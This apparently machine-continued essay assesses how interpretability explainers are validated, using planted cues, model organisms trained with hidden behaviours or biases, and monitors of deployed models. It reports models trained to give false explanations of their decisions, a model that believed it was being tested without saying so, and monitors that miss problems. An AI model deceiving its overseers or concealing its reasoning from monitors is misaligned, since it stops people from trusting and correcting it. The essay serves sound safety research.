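Both parts can penalise a correct explanation. In a linear model, feature $j$ contributes $w_j x_j$. If $x_j$ changes by $\delta$, the contribution and the output both change by $w_j\delta$, so the correct explanation has $R = 1$, the worst possible value. For $F$, suppose masking three features changes the output by 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Attributions equal to these effects give $F = 0.42$, but attributing everything to the first feature gives $F = 0.5$.

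Tan and colleagues propose a remedy that repeatedly perturbs features to check whether their attributions are stable. It reduced inversion by an average of 1.8% on synthetic data. This small gain is weak evidence that the explanations became more accurate, because the inversion score also depends on perturbing features. For synthetic data, they also propose comparing attributions with the known answers, which is a better check.

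### When validation can stop

Any validator might need validating, and so might the method that validates it. The sociologist Harry Collins called a similar problem in physics the *experimenters' regress*. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, scientists consider a result correct if it comes from a good instrument, but a good instrument is one that gives correct results. Collins argued that no formal criterion breaks this circle and that scientists end it by negotiating, influenced by their careers and interests.

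Researchers who test explanations can fall into the same circular reasoning. Basu and Chakraborty tried replacing words with placeholder symbols in GPT-2, which cut attention's win rate on short film reviews from 59.8% to 12.9%. They excluded this operation from their main tests because it produced degenerate outputs. Rejecting an operation just because its scores look wrong would be circular. A better reason to exclude this one is that GPT-2 was not trained with such placeholders, which researchers can establish without looking at the scores.

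Collins's main example was Joseph Weber's claim to have detected gravity waves, which six other experiments failed to confirm. Allan Franklin, who co-wrote the encyclopedia entry, replies that physicists had good reasons to reject the claim. Weber's critics sent acoustic pulses of known energy into their detectors and detected them, while Weber's analysis method missed such pulses. The critics also applied his method to their own data and found no waves. When Weber suggested that the real waves might be longer than expected, they searched for longer pulses.

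The acoustic pulses were a *surrogate signal*, a known substitute for the unknown thing that an instrument is meant to detect. Collins objected that detecting a surrogate doesn't independently establish that an instrument is reliable. Franklin replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics* that the surrogate is clearly adequate in most experiments, and that physicists work hard to test it when that is in doubt. He also points out that Collins accepted a clear end to the regress for one type of laser, which everyone agreed was working if it could vaporise concrete.

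A planted cue can serve as the surrogate signal for testing a validator. If a model's accuracy exceeds $p^*$, it provably uses the cue. The proof doesn't depend on masking, an explainer or a judge, so it ends the regress of checks that themselves need checking. Researchers can then measure how often the validator confirms true claims about such models and how often it confirms the explainer's false claims about them.

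Suppose a validator confirms 90% of the true claims and none of 30 unrelated false ones. The 95% upper limit on its rate of false confirmation is then about 10%, so in cases like these it is probably at least nine times as likely to agree with the explainer when a claim is true as when it is false. Once researchers have calibrated the validator and tested the specific ways it might share the explainer's mistakes, they can reasonably stop testing until someone has evidence of a new shared mistake, even though a critic can always suggest another possible one.

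Developers should decide when to stop correcting a validator before they know whether it agrees with their explainer. Einstein and de Haas stopped looking for errors in their measurement of a magnetic property of the electron when the result matched their theory, and later experiments settled on a different value. If developers keep correcting a validator until it agrees with their explainer, they can make the check circular, even if the two methods had separate errors at first.

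## Whether results on planted cues carry over to ordinary models

Tests on planted cues are useful to a hospital only if their results also hold for a classifier that nobody trained to use a known cue. The argument for expecting this goes as follows:

1. The explainer detects reliance that researchers planted.
2. Ordinary training produces reliance that takes a similar form inside the model.
3. Therefore, the explainer will detect reliance that came from ordinary training.

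The second premise is the weak one, because a relabelling proof can establish that a model uses a planted cue, but not that it represents the cue as it would one it had learned on its own. Training that concentrates on one cue might make that cue unusually prominent in the model's internal activity. This matters most for explainers that read internal activity, which researchers usually test on language models.

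### How researchers make model organisms

A *model organism* is a language model that researchers deliberately train to have a known behaviour. They mostly use three methods:

- **Demonstrations.** They fine-tune the model on conversations in which the assistant already behaves as intended.
- **Synthetic documents.** They fine-tune it on invented articles, advertisements and other texts that convey the behaviour indirectly.
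- **Preference training.** They show it pairs of responses, one with the behaviour and one without, and train it to favour the first. The usual algorithm is direct preference optimisation (DPO).

Before treating a planted behaviour as a known answer, researchers check how often it appears when it should and how often it appears in unrelated conversations. These checks cover only what the model does, but the training can also leave traces in its internal activity. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared 33 model organisms with the models they were made from. Even on unrelated text, the differences in internal activity revealed the purpose of the fine-tuning. The paper concludes that the planted behaviours are artificially easy to detect, and recommends mixing as much unrelated data as possible into the training.

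### The same behaviour from seven training methods

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) measured how much the training method affects what explainers find. They planted three harmless behaviours in two small language models, OLMo2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. The behaviours were a preference for Italian food, a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts, and a set of false beliefs about baking, such as that butter should come straight from the freezer.

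Six of the seven training methods start from a finished model and train it on demonstrations, synthetic documents or preference pairs, either alone or mixed one-to-one with unrelated data. The seventh, *integrated* training, adds the planted examples to the model's original preference training, where they make up less than 2.5% of the data. With some repeats and alternative datasets, the seven methods produced 61 models.

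A behaviour that appears more often is easier to detect, so Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training until all the training methods produced each behaviour at a similar rate. In OLMo, the false baking beliefs appeared in 23–31% of relevant responses, the preference for Italian food in 9–15% and the submarine behaviour in 75–81%. On unrelated prompts, the trained models showed the behaviour 0.14% of the time on average and never more than 1%. The main results exclude models trained on synthetic documents about submarines, because another language model could often guess the behaviour from OLMo's ordinary responses alone.

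These checks establish what each model tends to do, but not why it gave a particular response. Before any planting, OLMo favoured Italian food in 3.0% of relevant responses and mentioned submarines in 20.7%. After integrated training, the rates were 11.5% and 80.5%. If we treat the training like the hint in Tian and Pearl's formula, it was necessary for at least 74% of the responses that showed each behaviour after training, and up to about a quarter might have occurred anyway. So we can use these models to test whether an explainer finds the behaviour, but not to determine the right explanation for every response.

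Szablewski and colleagues tested four main explainers, mostly by comparing each model's internal activity with that of the model it came from:

- An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activity. A second language model, which doesn't know the planted behaviour, reads the answers and guesses what it is.
- *Steering* amplifies the difference in activity while the model writes. Another language model then guesses the behaviour from the resulting text.
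- The *logit lens* translates the activity at one layer directly into words. The score is the total probability of words related to the behaviour.
- The *Jacobian lens* does the same after correcting for how activity changes between layers.

The two lenses had an easier test, because the judge who scored their words already knew the behaviour.

The researchers also made 96 distilled models by fine-tuning fresh OLMo and Gemma models, each on responses from a "teacher" of the other type that already showed the behaviour. The distilled models showed the behaviour about as often as their teachers, but the activation oracles found it far less often.

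| How the model acquired the behaviour | Average accuracy of activation oracles |
|---|---|
| Direct training, all methods | 41.1% |
| Direct training, integrated method only | 10.8% |
| Distilled from a teacher trained on demonstrations | 28.9% |
| Distilled from a teacher trained on synthetic documents | 21.7% |
| Distilled from a teacher given separate preference training | 6.0% |
| Distilled from a teacher given integrated training | 4.8% |

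All the distilled models learned from demonstrations, so learning from demonstrations doesn't in itself make a behaviour easy to read. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the odd style of the original training data leaves a signature, which distilled models lack because they learn from their teacher's ordinary responses. That would explain the drop, but they haven't isolated which features of the data are responsible.

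The logit lens varied even more. The next table gives its scores for OLMo models with the submarine habit, at the last two layers.

| Training method | Responses that mention submarines | Second-to-last layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated | 80.5% | 0.012 | 0.034 |
| Preference pairs, mixed | 77.5% | 0.073 | 0.095 |
| Preference pairs, unmixed | 74.9% | 0.101 | 0.208 |
| Demonstrations, mixed | 76.6% | 0.008 | 0.162 |
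| Demonstrations, unmixed | 75.2% | 0.003 | 0.687 |

At the last layer, the highest score is about 20 times the lowest, even though the model with the lowest score mentions submarines most often. The model trained on unmixed demonstrations has the highest score at the last layer and the lowest at the layer before it. The result also depends on having the original model for comparison, because the score of 0.687 falls to 0.000012 without it.

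No training method consistently produced the models that were easiest to read. Integrated training gave the lowest or second-lowest scores for activation oracles and steering in every family, but otherwise the ranking varied with the behaviour, the explainer and sometimes the base model. Across eight comparisons with activation oracles in OLMo, mixing in unrelated data substantially lowered accuracy in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. Shuffling the training data had little effect, but Szablewski and colleagues tested this only with the baking beliefs, which were hard to detect anyway.

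Models with equal rates can still behave differently. One might express a single false baking belief whenever it is relevant, while another might express each of the eight occasionally. In an online summary of *The Model Organism Lottery*, the researchers suspect that the training methods instil the behaviours in ways their measure misses. Some of the variation between methods could therefore come from what the models learned to do, not only from how they represent it.

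### What one benchmark score is worth

A benchmark that uses one training method can report a precise score that says little about other models. Suppose researchers test an explainer on $k$ organisms, each made by a different method, with $n$ prompts for each. If its true success rate varies between methods with standard deviation $\tau$, and single results vary with standard deviation $\sigma$, the standard error of its average score is

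$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma^2}{kn}}$$

If $\tau$ is 0.2 and $\sigma$ is 0.5, testing 1,000 prompts on one organism gives a 95% margin of error of about ±39 percentage points. Researchers who considered only the variation between prompts would report ±3. Spreading the same prompts over organisms made by seven methods would reduce the true margin to about ±15.

Even that margin holds only if the seven methods are a random sample of the ones that matter. If ordinary training produces kinds of reliance that are not in the sample, testing more organisms will not correct the score.

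### Predicting a model's decisions

Finding a planted behaviour is of limited use if you can get the same information just by talking to the model. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures how much explainers help someone predict a model's decisions, beyond what examples of its behaviour reveal.

Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned 720 copies of the language model Gemma-2-2B to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten attributes. For each model, a random decision tree that used between one and four of the attributes determined the right answers. They kept only models that matched their tree's answers on more than 95% of validation examples. A model that ignored the attributes in its tree could not reach that accuracy if the other attributes didn't predict them.

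They trained a third of the models to explain their decisions correctly, a third to give a false explanation that named other attributes, and a third to give no explanation. Each test then had four steps:

1. Show a language model ten inputs with the target model's decisions, and add the output of one explainer for those inputs.
2. Have the language model write down the rule it thinks the target model follows.
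3. Have another language model apply that rule to 90 new inputs.
4. Count how many of its answers match the target model's decisions.

The table gives the average percentage of matches.

| Information beyond the ten examples | No explanation | Correct explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
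| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Search for decision trees that fit the examples | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

Only the two gradient-based explainers helped consistently. RelP, a variant of attribution patching, added about 4 to 6 percentage points. The 90% margins are about ±2 points, but comparisons between explainers are more precise than that because all of them were tested on the same models and examples. When models explained themselves correctly, asking them worked better than any tool that examined their internals.

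The last row shows how a planted rule can make prediction easier than it would be in practice. The search in that row uses no information from inside the models, yet it did almost as well as RelP when the models gave false explanations. It benefits from assuming that the rule is a decision tree, which an auditor of an ordinary model would have no reason to assume.

Accuracy also understates how well RelP identified the right attributes. Zhong and colleagues scored the attributes mentioned in the written rules, penalizing both omissions and false mentions. For the models with no explanation, RelP raised this score from 61.6 to 78.4 out of 100. Predicting the decisions also requires the right cut-off for each attribute, such as horsepower, and ten examples often aren't enough to find it.

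The other tools may have failed because they detected what the model encoded rather than what it relied on. In the car-buying models, the choice of attribute to score explained 47% of the variation in the logit lens's scores, and whether that attribute was in the tree explained only another 2%. For RelP, the choice of attribute explained 3%, and whether it was in the tree explained another 56%.

### When training damages the model

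Zhong and colleagues accept that their models are artificial, but argue that explainers' failures on them are still informative, because an explainer that can't find a short rule in a small model probably won't find a complicated one in a large model. This argument assumes that the planted cases are easier *for that explainer*, and later work on the same models gives a reason to doubt this.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, argue that an organism should satisfy three criteria:

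- **Behaviour.** It shows the planted behaviour when the trigger is present, and not when researchers remove the trigger.
- **Abilities.** It keeps the original model's general knowledge, quality of conversation and skill in any specialist field.
- **Naturalness.** Its written reasoning is hard to tell from the original model's, and changes in its internal activity don't give away the purpose of the training.

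They applied these criteria to 80 of the *Pando* models that had learned to give no explanation. The models kept 86% of the original model's score for conversation but reached only 47% of the maximum score for natural reasoning. Such a model could produce no text at all when asked for its reasons, so asking looks less useful than it would be with a normal model.

Wang and colleagues then used preference training to plant the same rules in fresh copies of Gemma, which avoided much of the damage caused by the first training. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose knowledge and conversation improved most. Changes in the criteria explained a further 25% of the variation in how much the logit lens improved. The logit lens's poor result in *Pando* may therefore be partly due to damage in the models, but this correlation doesn't establish that it would beat the ten examples on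 undamaged models.

A similar pattern appeared in 19 models from *The Model Organism Lottery*. The logit lens revealed the planted behaviour better in models that had kept more general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. But the models had three different behaviours between them, and this could explain the correlation. A habit involving submarines, for example, might be easy to read in individual words and also need little training to plant, which would leave more general knowledge intact. That would produce a correlation even if losing general knowledge had no effect on the lens.

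For a more realistic test, Wang and colleagues planted three biases about patients in Llama-3.1-8B: favouring a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, choosing aggressive treatment for young patients, and choosing low doses for Asian patients. Preference training preserved more medical accuracy than demonstrations did for all three. Mixing in general conversation made the models' reasoning less natural in all six comparisons, partly because the models picked up the formatting of the added data.

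They also moved each trained model part of the way back towards the original by averaging the weights. If $W_0$ are the original weights and $W_t$ the trained ones, the new weights are

$$W = (1-q)\,W_0 + q\,W_t$$

In one model with the age bias, the rate of biased answers barely changed as $q$ fell from 1 to 0.8, but it dropped below the researchers' threshold when $q$ was 0.6 or less. Medical accuracy and the naturalness of the reasoning recovered as $q$ fell. These averaged models scored best overall on the criteria for each bias.

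More natural models were not consistently harder or easier to explain. Among models with the race bias, the Jacobian lens returned more words related to the bias for those with higher medical accuracy (a correlation of 0.49). Among models with the gender bias, it returned fewer for those that were better at conversation (−0.40). The researchers tested 163 models, but many differed only in their training settings, so the evidence is weaker than 163 independent models would provide.

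### When a success or a failure carries over

A success on planted cues carries over to ordinary models if the planted cues are at least as hard to detect as natural ones, and a failure carries over if they are at least as easy. The evidence differs between explainers. Activation oracles did much better on directly trained models than on distilled ones, so their successes on ordinary model organisms may be inflated. The logit lens may do worse on damaged models, so its failures may be exaggerated.

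These findings are compatible because narrow training can make a model "unnatural" in two ways. It can leave a signature that makes a behaviour easier to read, and it can damage the model's normal activity and make the behaviour harder to read. An explainer's score depends on both effects, and researchers can't tell from the score alone which was larger.

Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* gives an example of such a signature in models trained on documents about a fictional AI system called PRISM-4. Of 18,584 responses to prompts that didn't mention the system, 15.2% referred to it or its fictional developer. In a sample of these, 41% had no connection to the prompt. An explainer could score well by picking up this leaked content. A developer of the models replied that Arcadia's separate finding of broken reasoning probably came from training those models without reasoning,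 and that the main results used other models. Another commenter thought most of the evidence for general damage was weak.

More realistic training should narrow the gap, and integrated training and weight averaging are sensible ways to make training more realistic. But low explainer scores don't prove that an organism is realistic. Distilled models are harder to interpret than directly trained ones, and could also be harder to interpret than models with natural behaviours. If developers kept only the organisms that defeated their explainers, they would make the benchmark harder without making it more representative.

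Some researchers build worst-case model organisms, so that a method that works on them should also work on ordinary models. A commenter on *Three types of model organism* objects that this is only a hope, because nobody knows whether the constructed worst case is harder than the real one. The commenter argues that model organisms can show that a failure is possible but not that it won't happen.

Practical experience is mixed. Anthropic had four teams investigate a model with a hidden objective, and reports that methods from this exercise informed its later audits of production models. This suggests the methods were useful, but it doesn't show how many naturally occurring problems they would miss. The organiser of the project described in *Lessons from building a model organism testbed* judged its model organisms too simple for the results to transfer even to current leading models.

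### Cues that nobody planted

Researchers can also test explainers on reliance that arose naturally, as hint tests already do. In these tests, researchers add the hint to the input, but the model's tendency to defer to a professor or a dog comes from its ordinary training. Repeated sampling can establish that tendency without using the explainer.

Researchers could directly test the weak premise that results on planted cues carry over to ordinary models. They could choose a hint that one model already follows, train a second model to follow it equally strongly, and compare how often an explainer detects the hint's influence in each. A large difference would mean that results from the second model don't carry over to the first, at least for that hint and explainer.

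Researchers can also find natural cues through an explainer's output. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe another's internal activity in words, and a third to reconstruct the activity from the description. In a pre-release audit of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so. The researchers corroborated their findings with independent methods.

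That confirmation is valuable because nobody planted the belief, although a belief that a model encodes need not affect its behaviour.

Testing only the cues that an explainer identifies hides the ones it misses. This is hard to correct with natural cues, because the test set can't include a cue that nobody has discovered.

A second search for cues, carried out without the explainer, can help estimate what share of a model's natural cues the explainer detects. But the estimate can be too high if both searches find obvious cues more easily, even when neither uses the other's results. Suppose a model relies on 100 natural cues, of which 20 are obvious and 80 are subtle. An explainer finds 80% of the obvious cues and 5% of the subtle ones, or 20 in total. A separate search finds 50% of the obvious cues and 5% of the subtle ones, or 14 in total. On average, the explainer will have found 8.2 of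 those 14, so it will appear to detect 59% of the cues when it really detects 20%.

A list of cues drawn from hospital records, such as the scanner, the ward and the time of day, reduces this bias because it doesn't depend on how noticeable the cues are. But it leaves out anything the hospital doesn't record.

The same problem affects monitoring of models in use. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) describes a shift at Anthropic towards interpretability research with nearer-term safety uses, partly because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Anthropic runs monitors based on tools that turn a model's internal activity into text, but its interpretability team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

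Researchers can count a monitor's false alarms by investigating the alarms it raises, but to estimate its misses they must check cases in which it raised none. Suppose a monitor raises no alarm in a million conversations, and researchers thoroughly examine a random 1,000 of them without finding a problem. The 95% upper limit on the rate of missed problems is then about 0.3%, which allows for about 3,000 in the full million.
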